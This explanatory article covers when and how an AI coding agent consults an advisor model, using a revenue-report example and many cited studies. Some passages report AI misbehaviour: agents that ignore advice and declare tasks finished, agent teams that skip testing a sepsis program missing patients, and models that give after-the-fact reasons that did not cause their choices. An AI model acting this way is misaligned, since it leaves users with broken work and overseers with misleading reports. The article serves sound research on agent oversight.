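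The limit of four probably exaggerates ARIA's advantage over constant consultation. An agent that asks at every point has often used up its advice before the final check, where ARIA made more than half of its consultations on SWE-bench. With a limit of ten, the agent that always asked solved 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks, more than ARIA, though it used nearly twice as much advice. But the higher limit lowered the success rate on τ²-bench.

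When the coordinating model decided for itself when to ask, its main weakness was that it asked too rarely. It made only 0.4 to 0.6 requests per task, and 64 to 77% of them came in the last third of the run. These requests seem to have been useful, because the model did about as well as random consultation with far fewer of them.

### What ARIA did at the start and at the end

Advice given only at the first decision point did little for the success rate, as the table shows, although Sowietzki and colleagues call this point "frame" and the name suggests a natural place to catch a framing error. They trained ARIA three times on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, none of the three versions consulted at this point, and on each of the other benchmarks two of three did.

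The result suggests that a check is worth little at the start of a run, at least for coding, but not that an agent's framing never needs checking. "Frame" is only a label for the first position in a run, before the agent has produced any output. The advisor sees little more than the request at that point, and there may be no diagnosis yet for it to question.

ARIA's most consistent choice was to consult before delivery when the latest output had no error and the agent had already received advice, which it did in eight of its nine versions. A framing error could easily be present then, because a correct fix for the wrong problem produces no errors. Some of the benefit may come from extra revision, though, since the agent got another round if the advisor judged the work to be off track at this check, but not if ARIA didn't consult.

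Sowietzki and colleagues used a language model to assign a main cause to each remaining failure. When the first model worked alone on SWE-bench, inadequate checking was the main cause of 86% of failures. With ARIA this fell to 34%, and the most common cause, at 58%, was that the first model ignored advice. Human annotators checked 40 labels from various conditions and agreed with 35, but with only 7 of the 10 from ARIA's runs. When the advisor's last review in a checked run marked the work as off track, the first model had received the advice but declared the task finished anyway.

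Ignored advice was never the main cause when the coordinating model had chosen when to ask. That may be because it received so little advice, but a model may also pay more attention to advice it has requested. If so, a program that forces consultations ensures that the model gets advice but makes it more likely to ignore that advice. The analysis has no category for framing errors, so it doesn't show how many of them ARIA's consultations corrected.

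### Too early and too late

Anthropic recommends a first call between these two extremes. Under its suggested instructions, the first model finds the relevant files or fetches a source, then consults the second model before writing anything or committing to an interpretation. It also consults the second model when it is stuck, is considering a change of approach, or believes it has finished.

Anthropic also tested a reminder for first models that had not consulted the advisor by their second turn. The reminder raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet models and slightly lowered the success rate of Opus models. After the reminder, 98% of Haiku runs and 74% of Sonnet runs called the advisor immediately. On tasks where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later, success rates were 3 to 4 points lower with the reminder.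 Anthropic explains that a call made before the model has read the problem gives the advisor little information and can replace a better-timed call. It advises developers to measure when their first model normally first calls the advisor, and to send any reminder later than that.

The revenue report shows the problem with consulting the advisor too early or too late. Before the agent has opened anything, the advisor's only information is that the total is $1,140 too high. It can't rule out rounding without the number of order lines, which is only 600. Ten turns later, it could use that number to rule out rounding, but by then the agent has rewritten the script and its tests pass, so the problem looks fixed. The best time to ask is after the agent has read the script and listed the tables, but before it changes anything. Even then, the agent may already have attributed the error to rounding,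 so a developer who wants an independent diagnosis should get it from a blind solver at this point.

A fixed turn number is a poor way to decide when to ask, because some tasks need two turns of exploration and others need ten. Anthropic's alternative is to require the first model to call the advisor before its first edit or other change, even if the edit is a single line. In the instruction, this is "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". A model with a framing error needs such a rule because the task doesn't appear difficult to it. A close variant raised Haiku's success rate by about 7.5 points on a coding benchmark but lowered it by about 4 points on a benchmark of 1,266 web-browsing questions. With Opus, the variant raised scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had been asking too little, but lowered them by about as much on others because the model then asked when there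 was nothing to plan.

These are averages from Anthropic's own tests, most of them without sample sizes, and they don't show how many of the corrected errors were framing errors. The rule is also only an instruction, and several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5, reject the setting that would force a call. But the developer's program carries out the agent's edits, so it can block the first edit until the transcript contains a consultation.

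### Four ways to ask

How a question is worded determines how much a correct answer can help. Here are four questions an advisor might receive about the revenue report, each with a reasonable answer.

| Question | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|
| Which rounding rule should the script use? | Add the exact amounts and round once at the end. |
| Is this plan sound? | Yes, the new code rounds correctly and the tests cover it. |
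| What else could explain the $1,140? | Refunds, cancelled orders, duplicate orders or sales tax. |
| What evidence would show that this is the wrong problem? | Add up last night's exact amounts. If the total is still far above $17,100, rounding isn't the cause. |

The question about rounding rules assumes the diagnosis is correct. "Is this plan sound?" lets an advisor object, but the advisor can answer it without looking beyond the plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases where a critic model had endorsed another model's wrong answer. In 85 to 100% of them, the critic had accepted the other model's framing, such as its rule or its way of dividing up the problem, and checked the answer against that framing instead of the problem statement. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the weakest reviewer often restated the first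 model's reasoning in more polished language and declared it correct.

None of the experiments described here tested all four questions on an advisor consulted about an agent's wrong diagnosis. The evidence for preferring the last two questions is thin and comes from related tasks.

The closest test is a small part of Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They introduced flaws into sound explanations of moral judgments about pictured situations by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. A model then checked the explanations under three instructions.

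| What the instruction asked | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | Sound explanations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Which of these three defined kinds of error is present, if any? | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Is a necessary premise missing? (added emphasis) | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

The column for missing steps is the most relevant, because the revenue agent's reasoning also leaves something out. The general question missed more than two thirds of the missing steps. Describing the possible kinds of error helped a great deal and caused no extra false alarms, but pressing the model to look for one kind made it wrongly flag half of the sound explanations. Suppose 20 of 100 plans leave out something essential. At these rates, the general question would find 6 of them and wrongly flag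 16 sound plans, describing the kinds of error would find 16 and wrongly flag 16, and pressing for one kind would find 18 and wrongly flag 40. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also warns that more elaborate instructions can make models criticise correct code more often.

Park and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a reviewer finds the most when the person writing the instruction already suspects the right kind of error. The question "Does the script subtract refunds?" would solve the owner's problem, but only someone who had thought of refunds would ask it. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they warned agents about bad suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, a general warning reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 46.7% to 18.3%, and naming the wrong suggestion reduced it to 3.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the general warning didn't help that model.

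Asking "What else could explain this?" avoids the circularity because it asks for alternatives without naming one. The best evidence for asking this, and for asking what would prove the diagnosis wrong, comes from *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on a version of a psychological test from 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4 and 6, and proposes other triples to find out whether they fit too. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" whether the rule is that or "any increasing numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules.

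The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Jhaveri and colleagues then told them either to make the next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect or to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the instructions raised the average share of rules found from 42% to 56%. The strongest of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%. Among the five that answered directly, the instruction to try opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%.

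These models were doing the task themselves, not advising, and every test they ran gave a reliable answer. An advisor without tools can't run a test, but it can propose one for the agent to run, which is why it helps to ask for evidence. If the advisor only lists four other possible causes, the agent has to judge which is most likely and may still prefer rounding. Adding up the exact amounts takes one command and would change the total by at most $3.

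How the first model states its own view may also matter. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on factual questions followed by an opinion, which was worded in 21 different ways. A wrong opinion misled the models most when it was presented as shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?"), which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most harmful wording, which attributed the opinion to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. An opinion from someone who was "not very sure" had the least influence, whether it was right or wrong. So "we've traced this to rounding" is probably a bad way to begin a request for advice. But Gong and colleagues found that labelling a draft as unverified made no difference, so cautious wording can't replace leaving the conclusion out.

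Small changes in wording may not matter if the task stays the same. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 scientific papers, and three neutral rewordings of its instructions did not change the study's conclusions. When instructed to give weight to style, it began to prefer papers written in native-sounding English. A designer should therefore spend less time polishing the wording of "is this plan sound?" than deciding what the advisor must produce, such as a rival cause and a test that would distinguish it from the agent's proposed cause.

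The first model shouldn't decide when to ask or what to ask, because it would ask about rounding rather than its framing. A program can instead send the second model the same questions at every checkpoint. In Anthropic's tool, the developer can put these questions in a line addressed to the advisor.

### Making someone responsible for the framing

In an ordinary consultation, neither model is assigned to check the diagnosis. The agent may take the advisor's silence about it as confirmation, while the advisor treats it as already established. Psychologists call a similar effect in groups of people diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less likely to act because someone else might.

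Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal (catch at least 95% of cases) and a cost goal that made the safety goal impossible to meet in full. Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two less capable models.

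Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real patient records, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, though the researchers only observed them and did not control them.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when their instructions told them to consider the whole system's safety. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't either. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points. On a second task, a news recommender, the safety lead alone made almost no difference,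 and the combination gained 8.5 points.

This suggests giving the advisor one explicit duty, which is to decide whether the agent is working on the right problem, and leaving code review to a separate consultation. The safety-focused reviews failed, so adding a line about the wider goal to an ordinary review may not be enough. The successful lead also had the ability to test the whole system and the authority to change it, which an advisor usually lacks. A designer can partly make up for this by letting the advisor name one test that the agent must run before its first edit.

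No one yet knows whether such a duty would catch framing errors. Srinivasan and colleagues studied a goal that every agent had in writing, whereas a framing error concerns something nobody has noticed. In the debates Pitre and colleagues analysed, assigning roles and adding a supervisor had no detectable effect on wrong framings.

An advisor whose job is to object may object to everything. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while specific criticism of its reasoning rarely did. The advisor's instructions should therefore let it say that the diagnosis fits the evidence, and require it to give a reason whenever it disagrees.

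## Getting the first model to use the advice well

An advisor may tell the revenue agent to look for refunds, and the agent may still spend the rest of its run improving the rounding. In Sowietzki and colleagues' coding runs with ARIA, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures. Experiments on models only partly support instructing them to take advice more seriously. People tend to give advice less weight than it deserves, and a model similarly tends to keep an answer that it can see it has already given. Without such an answer in view, it gives up its own opinion too easily, especially in favor of a mistake it was already inclined to make.

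### Keeping an answer and giving it up

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, ran a judge-advisor experiment in which the judge was a language model. In the first turn of each trial, the model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In the second, it read that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral condition, "xx" replaced the other model's answer. The first model could then change its answer. The other model didn't exist, so the experimenters could choose its answer and accuracy.

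They also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer. In half of the conditions they left the answer in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a person's earlier answer this way, because people remember what they said. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often its final answer differed from its first.

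| Advice | Earlier answer shown | Earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% (implied by the average) |
| Same answer | 0% | almost 0% |
| Opposite answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The model followed opposing advice less than half as often when it could see its earlier answer. It wasn't simply copying that answer, because when the experimenters replaced it with a wrong one in a version with very easy questions, the model changed it in 74.5% of cases. The effect nearly disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

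Kumaran and colleagues then compared the model's confidence with that of a Bayesian observer, which updates exactly as much as the advisor's stated accuracy warrants. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. Of 400 answers held with 75% confidence, 300 would be right, and the advisor would wrongly oppose 90 of them. It would rightly oppose 70 of the 100 wrong answers. The model's answer would therefore be right in 90 of the 160 disagreements, or 56%, so a Bayesian observer would keep it.

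When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden from it, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the Bayesian observer's. In the example, a change of that size would lower the model's confidence from 75% to about 27%, so it would switch answers. Supporting advice changed Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as much as the observer's. Even when the prompt said the advisor was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not unless it was at least 77% confident in its own answer.

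When the model could see its earlier answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, but seeing the answer also raised its confidence, which offset much of the overreaction. Its final confidence was on average 9 percentage points above the Bayesian observer's, compared with 30 points below when the answer was hidden. Hiding the answer made the model easier to persuade but moved its confidence further from the right level. A high rate of changed answers doesn't show that a model uses advice well. Most of the opposing advice in this experiment was wrong, because the experimenters had set the difficulty so that about three quarters of first answers were right.

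Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see those answers. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the advice they received was a single letter with no reason given, so the percentages are not estimates for a current agent.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of this result, but none has repeated the whole design on a current frontier model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six recent open-weight models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. This matches the finding about attribution, but the study measured confidence, not whether models took advice.

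A model can stick to a choice even when it was arbitrary. In one test in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), random sampling determined which option a model picked, and the experimenters left that pick in the conversation. The model later preferred the same option in about 99% of cases.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models are generally attached to their own work. Models from four families wrote drafts and then saw one fix to each draft, which a program had already verified as good. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the fix in the same conversation, and a model from another family made the same decision afresh. The models that wrote the drafts were hardly more likely to reject the fix than the other models were. In two families they were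 slightly more likely to reject it, and in the other two slightly less likely.

The form of the advice may explain the different results. Gemma was told only that another model had picked the other letter, whereas these authors could inspect the proposed change and see what it fixed. The changes also corrected slips in following instructions, so an author could accept one without changing its interpretation of the task. The revenue agent would have to change its interpretation.

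### How advice changes a model's answer

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by Kawada and Kellis, gives the most detailed account of what happens to a model's opinion when advice arrives. They tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families in more than ten million trials, with problems ranging from arithmetic to genetics. In their account, the change has four steps:

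1. Before the advice, the model gives each possible answer some probability. The experimenters measured these probabilities by leaving the advice out.
2. When advice arrives, the model discounts its own opinion by raising each probability to a power w. If w is 1, the opinion keeps its full strength, and if w is 0, all answers become equally likely.
3. The advice multiplies the value for the proposed answer by some factor, which is the push.
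4. The values are rescaled so that they add up to 100% again.

A rational receiver has a w of exactly 1, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probabilities by the strength of the new evidence and doesn't otherwise weaken them. In nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

This invented example applies the steps to the revenue report, with a w of 0.5 (taking square roots) and a push of 4. Before the advice, the agent rates rounding as the most likely cause. The last three columns show its ratings after an advisor names one of the causes.

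| Cause | Before advice | After discounting | Advisor names refunds | Advisor names duplicate orders | Advisor names rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 80% | 60% | 33% | 43% | 86% |
| Refunds | 16% | 27% | 59% | 19% | 10% |
| Duplicate orders | 4% | 13% | 7% | 38% | 5% |

An agent with a w of 1 and the same push would still favour rounding, by 54% to 43%, after refunds are suggested. The discounting helps here because refunds are the true cause, but it would help a wrong suggestion just as much.

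The real pushes were far stronger than 4. They multiplied the odds of the proposed answer by at least about 1,000, which is why models often adopted answers they had thought very unlikely. The formula is an approximation, since some of the push raised the odds of answers close to the proposed one. No one has fitted it to competing diagnoses of a software problem.

The weight w measures how much of its own opinion a language model keeps, so it differs from the weight of advice in the experiments on people, and a low w is roughly the reverse of egocentric discounting. A low w is compatible with what Kumaran and colleagues found, because the models that Kawada and Kellis tested had an opinion but hadn't yet stated an answer. That resembles their hidden condition, in which Gemma changed its answer too easily.

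All nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested kept less of their own opinion when the proposed answer came from a tool (w between 0.00 and 0.44) than when a user suggested it (w between 0.30 and 0.85). Anthropic's advisor returns its advice as a tool result, which might make the first model more compliant, although none of the nine was a Claude model.

If a developer sends the first model two pieces of advice, such as a blind diagnosis followed by a review of the plan, the order may matter too. When a second message arrived, the models again gave less weight to their current opinion, including what they had taken from the first message, so the later message tended to count for more. If a blind solver proposes refunds and a reviewer then approves the rounding plan, the approval has an advantage because it came second. A program could avoid this by delivering both in one message, but the experiments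 didn't test that.

### Mistakes a model was already inclined to make

In the example, advice of the same strength raises the probability of rounding to 86%, refunds to 59% and duplicate orders to only 38%. Advice works more easily when the model already gives the suggested answer a higher probability, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models more readily accept the wrong answers they tend to give themselves. For each arithmetic problem, they found the wrong answer that a model gave most often by itself. They then proposed either that answer or one that was equally far from the truth but that the model had never given. Gemma 4 31B, the most resistant model on average, adopted 6.4% of the unfamiliar errors and 65.4% of its own typical errors. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted about 65% of the unfamiliar errors and 99% of their own. All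 nine models adopted their own errors more often, though the difference was only 6 percentage points in a small Qwen model that accepted nearly everything.

A first model therefore most easily accepts advice that repeats a premise it shares with the advisor. If the advisor also blames rounding, the first model has little reason to object. If the advisor suggests refunds, the first model has to reconsider an explanation it thought unlikely, and seeing its own earlier answer may also make it less willing to switch. Gemma 3 never changed its answer when it could see that answer and the advisor agreed with it.

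An advisor that shares the first model's mistakes will tend to have its advice accepted more often than one that challenges them. This is another reason not to judge an advisor by how often the first model accepts its advice.

In the experiment with Gemma, the model probably overrated supporting advice, even though its reaction was modest. The Bayesian observer treats the advisor's errors as independent of the first model's, but the prompt described the advisor as a model "trained on exactly the same dataset", which is a good reason to expect shared errors. Agreement between two such models should raise confidence by less than the observer's calculation allows.

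### The same advice can help one model and harm another

A wrong suggestion does more damage when the model would have been right without it. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers that were close to the correct ones. On arithmetic problems that a model could almost never solve, this raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because the suggestion pointed to roughly the right place. Where a model was right 76.3% of the time on its own, the same kind of suggestion lowered its accuracy to 22.4%. A suggestion based on the wrong framing probably doesn't help even when the model would have been wrong anyway, since correct work on the rounding brings the agent no closer to the refunds.

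We can use these figures to estimate how reliable an advisor has to be if we assume that right advice would raise the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 95% (the 95% is invented for this example). If the advisor is right in a share r of cases, consulting it leaves accuracy unchanged when 0.95r + 0.224(1 − r) = 0.763, or r ≈ 0.74. An advisor that is right on 70% of these problems would therefore lower this model's accuracy, though it would help a model that could hardly solve any of them.

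This is a reason to consult selectively, but not to avoid consulting. With an advisor that was right 80% of the time, always consulting lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with consulting only where it helped, while never consulting lowered it by 18 to 35 points. These figures cover problems that the models solved sometimes but not always. A developer whose first model is nearly always right should expect always consulting to compare less favourably with never consulting.

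### Adopting an answer after rejecting it

Kawada and Kellis found that models often failed to use checks they were able to perform, so we can't assume that a capable first model will check the advice and ignore it if it is wrong. They gave all twelve models logic puzzles in which the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every statement in a set is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the statements.

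When asked to judge a proposed solution, with room to work it through, eleven of the twelve models rejected 90 to 100% of the wrong ones. When asked to solve the puzzle after a tool or user had proposed the same wrong solution, the models adopted it in 93 to 100% of the cases where they had rejected it as checkers. Qwen3 32B rejected every wrong solution as a checker and adopted every one as a solver. In physics and molecular biology, models adopted 42 to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected.

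Part of the explanation is that the models reasoned very little before answering. In the physics and biology tasks, ten of the twelve typically used no more than 33 tokens of reasoning, although they could have used 4,096. Gemma 4 31B was the exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong answers when it had to answer at once. When allowed to reason, it adopted 45% where it reasoned least and 21% where it reasoned most. A frontier agent that reasons at length may behave more like Gemma than like the others. Even so, developers can't assume that a model that can spot bad advice will reject it in the middle of a task.

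### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models follow the same answer more readily when it has a more impressive label. Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, general reasoning and moral judgment. Each prompt ended with a sentence stating that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had given a particular answer. That answer was set at random to be right half the time, so the label carried no information about accuracy.

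With nine others who were wrong, the models gave the wrong answer this often:

| Questions | Other language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| General reasoning | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgment | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Advice from friends influenced the models about as much as advice from other language models. That influence was small on the reading questions, because the models got only 10 to 12% of them wrong without any advice.

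A second experiment showed the models opposite answers from one person and one language model. The models seldom changed the answer they had given alone. When they did, they moved towards the person's answer in 81 to 95% of cases if the person was an expert, depending on the set of questions, but in only 28 to 40% if the person was a friend.

By contrast, Gong and colleagues found that labelling a draft as a teammate's or an unverified tool's made no difference. Both findings can be right. Bajaj and Tiganj gave the models a bare "yes" or "no", so the label was the only clue to its quality. Gong and colleagues gave them a worked draft, so the models could also judge the argument itself. They also didn't test labelling the draft as a human expert's. Neither study found much difference between the ordinary labels it compared.

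Another possible explanation, that Gong and colleagues' reviewers had evidence of their own, fits the results less well. The expert label had a similar effect on the reading questions, which came with a passage to answer from, and the general reasoning questions, which did not. An experiment that varied both the label and the amount of reasoning would settle the matter.

Describing the advisor as an expert is a poor way to get more from it, because the description also makes wrong advice more persuasive. In the earlier worked example, the advisor gives right advice on 100 of the first model's errors and wrong advice on 80 of its right answers. If the label makes the first model 10 percentage points more likely to follow both kinds of advice, then by the gain formula it fixes 10 more errors and spoils 8 more right answers. For framing errors, where the advisor is right on only 10 tasks, it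 would fix one more error and still spoil 8 more right answers.

### Hiding the earlier answer

Hiding the first model's earlier answer has the most direct experimental support of the changes a developer could make. It raised Gemma's uptake of opposing advice from 39.2% to 85.0%. In an agent, the whole transcript reveals the earlier answer, so deleting one message would not be enough. A program could instead have a fresh session make the decision, given the owner's message, the evidence and the two diagnoses (rounding and refunds), without any sign of which one the first model had made.

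Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that having a different model give the final answer can help. On questions where the draft was wrong, hiding the draft and letting a different model answer raised accuracy by 22 to 31 percentage points. Changing the model accounted for 11 to 24 of those points. Some of that gain came from replacements that were better at the task. The researchers also used the known answers to identify the wrong drafts, which a developer can't do in advance.

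Hiding the answer has two limits. It removes the model's attachment to its answer but not its overreaction to opposing advice, so right answers also become easier to overturn. And a model can repeat a mistake even when it can't see its earlier answer. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), models that had answered a question wrongly without reasoning often reached the same wrong answer when they solved it again with full reasoning. A fresh session that reads a script full of rounding may well choose rounding again. For both reasons, the fresh session should have the result of a check before it decides.

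### Asking for the error and the evidence

The advisor should name the claim it thinks is wrong and give the evidence. Gong and colleagues compared several messages to reviewers that had a wrong draft. Telling the reviewer where the error was improved its answers most. A general warning helped less, and naming the wrong place didn't help. Wang and colleagues' coding models likewise fixed 89% of linked defects when told which of their claims was false. In both studies, someone who already knew the answer had located the error.

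This doesn't show that specific advice is safe. All the drafts in that comparison were wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a precise but mistaken objection would make a reviewer abandon a correct draft. Specific objections are still useful because the first model, or a program, can test them. "Are you sure about the rounding?" gives the agent nothing to look up. A more useful objection would be that 600 order lines can't produce a rounding error of more than $3, and that the script never reads the refunds table. The agent can confirm both points in a minute.

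### Settling conflicts with a check

If the agent blames rounding and the advisor blames refunds, the agent should run a check whose result depends on which diagnosis is right. It could add up last night's exact amounts, as suggested earlier, because the total would come to $17,100 only if rounding were the cause.

Asking the first model how sure it is would be a poor substitute. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The model's internal probabilities better predicted whether the answer was right, but developers often can't access them.

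More thought doesn't reliably settle a conflict either. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* also looked at questions where Qwen3 8B reached one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. When the model had to choose between them, it chose the final answer at least 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that one in 0% of cases on one set of questions and 6.7% on another. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four families on judgment calls designed to provoke common biases, and found no model whose bias reliably shrank as it reasoned longer.

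In the logic puzzles, models could tell that a solution was wrong and still used it, which is a reason to make the check binding. A developer's program can block edits until the command and its output appear in the transcript. The program can also compare the new total with $17,100, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the agent acting on what it finds.

### Recording why the first model rejected advice

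A record of rejected advice lets a developer check later whether the first model tends to reject the right advice. None of the studies here tested whether keeping such a record improves decisions, so this rule has the least support.

The reasons in the record may also be unreliable. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that when a randomly sampled choice was left in the conversation, the model later gave an explanation that fitted the choice but couldn't have caused it. When the conversation had included both a choice and a reason from the start, the model repeated that reason. This favours having the agent write down its grounds before it decides. It would first record which result would make it follow the advice, then run the check, then decide.

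The same caution applies to the verified fixes that authors rejected in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. In 38 of 39 rejections, the author said the fix was inadequate or broke something. That sounds like careful reviewing rather than attachment to a draft, but it relies on the authors' own explanations, which are weaker evidence than a command and its output.

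The newest Opus models return encrypted advice when used as advisors, so the developer can read why the first model rejected the advice but not the advice itself. This is a reason to test with Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

### Anthropic's suggested instructions

Anthropic suggests a short text instructing the first model to give the advice "serious weight", but to adapt if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. If the model's own findings conflict with the advice, it should call the advisor again, describe the conflict and ask what would break the tie, rather than "silently switch".

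Telling the first model to give advice "serious weight" is reasonable when the advisor is much stronger, and Anthropic's tool requires an advisor at least as capable as the first model. The instruction might have helped in the runs where ARIA's advice was ignored. But as a general instruction, it probably makes the first model more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, as the expert label did. It also applies to approval, so an agent whose advisor has endorsed the rounding plan is told to take that endorsement seriously.

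The exception for primary sources is better because it depends on what the evidence shows about a particular claim. But it may not be enough by itself, since Gong and colleagues' reviewers followed wrong drafts about as often even when told to put the evidence first.

For framing errors, the most useful sentence in the instruction is "A passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong". If the advisor brings up refunds, the revenue agent might reply that its tests pass, but those tests don't cover refunds.

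Calling the advisor again is better than switching silently, because models readily give way to opposing advice. Anthropic's reason for the second call is that the advisor may have underweighted evidence it had already seen, and a second look can correct that. When the disagreement is about a fact that neither model has looked up, the call can't settle it, because the advisor has no tools. The agent would do better to add up last night's refunds first and call again only if the result doesn't settle the disagreement. If it can't think of a suitable check, it can ask the advisor for one.

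It isn't known how much this text contributes. The instructions described earlier, which raised Haiku's success rate on a coding benchmark, include it. They also specify when to call the advisor and require a call before the first edit, and any of these could have caused the gain.

The larger gap is that the procedure for conflicts starts only when there is a conflict. If both models blame rounding, the first model has nothing to raise and no reason to check anything. A developer could add an instruction that applies to agreement as well:

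> Before your first edit, run one check whose result would be different if your diagnosis were wrong. Do this even if the advisor agrees with you, and record the command and its output.

This wording is untested, and an agent could satisfy it with a check that proves nothing, such as rerunning its own tests.

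## Testing whether the consultation catches framing errors

A consultation step can raise the share of tasks solved even if it catches only slips. To find out whether it also catches framing errors, a developer has to put some into the first model's work and count how many remain after the consultation, much as Farrag planted defects in design documents.

### Planting a wrong diagnosis

1. Collect tasks with a known correct framing, such as old support tickets with a confirmed cause. Check that perfect work on the wrong diagnosis would still leave each task unsolved.
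2. Put a plausible wrong diagnosis early in the transcript, in the first model's own voice and before its first edit.
3. Confirm that the evidence against it is within reach. For the revenue report, the advisor needs the owner's two totals and either the list of tables or a way to look it up.
4. Make a control version of each task, in which the transcript states the right diagnosis just as confidently.
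5. Save the transcript just before the consultation and start every condition from that point.

The planted diagnosis has to affect the result. Wang and colleagues found false claims in the reasoning behind 96.7% of successful runs, but these were often harmless because the agent recovered or its patch didn't depend on them. The diagnosis should also sound ordinary. According to the item-writing instructions for *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test for search agents, a false premise works best in what sounds like a normal user's question. Finally, the diagnosis should be worded as the first model's own, because in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma held on to an earlier answer much less when the prompt attributed it to another model.

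Some models can't be tested with an invented history. Xiao and Yu (2026) had to leave Claude Fable 5 out of one experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* because its safety layer blocked fabricated tool calls.

Planted errors also mainly test whether a framing passes from one model to the other, because the developer thought of them and the advisor might never have made them. To test for mistakes that both models would make separately, the developer also needs errors that the first model made unprompted. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 programming tasks. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch every time and every patch failed. The five patches for such a task were far more alike than patches for different tasks, which suggests a fixed misreading rather than bad luck. On 8 of the 50 tasks, no model succeeded in any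 run. Tasks like these are good candidates for the test, once someone has confirmed that a misreading caused the failures.

### Five conditions and four scores

| Condition | What happens at the saved point |
|---|---|
| No consultation | The first model carries on |
| Second look | The first model reviews its own work, spending as much as the consultation would cost |
| Existing consultation | The advisor gets what it gets in normal use |
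| Neutral briefing | The advisor gets the user's words, the evidence and the constraints, but no diagnosis |
| Perfect advice | Someone who knows the answer names the false claim, the right cause and the evidence |

Without the second look for comparison, the developer might credit the advisor with a gain that came from extra work. Giving the first model perfect advice shows the most any advisor could achieve with it.

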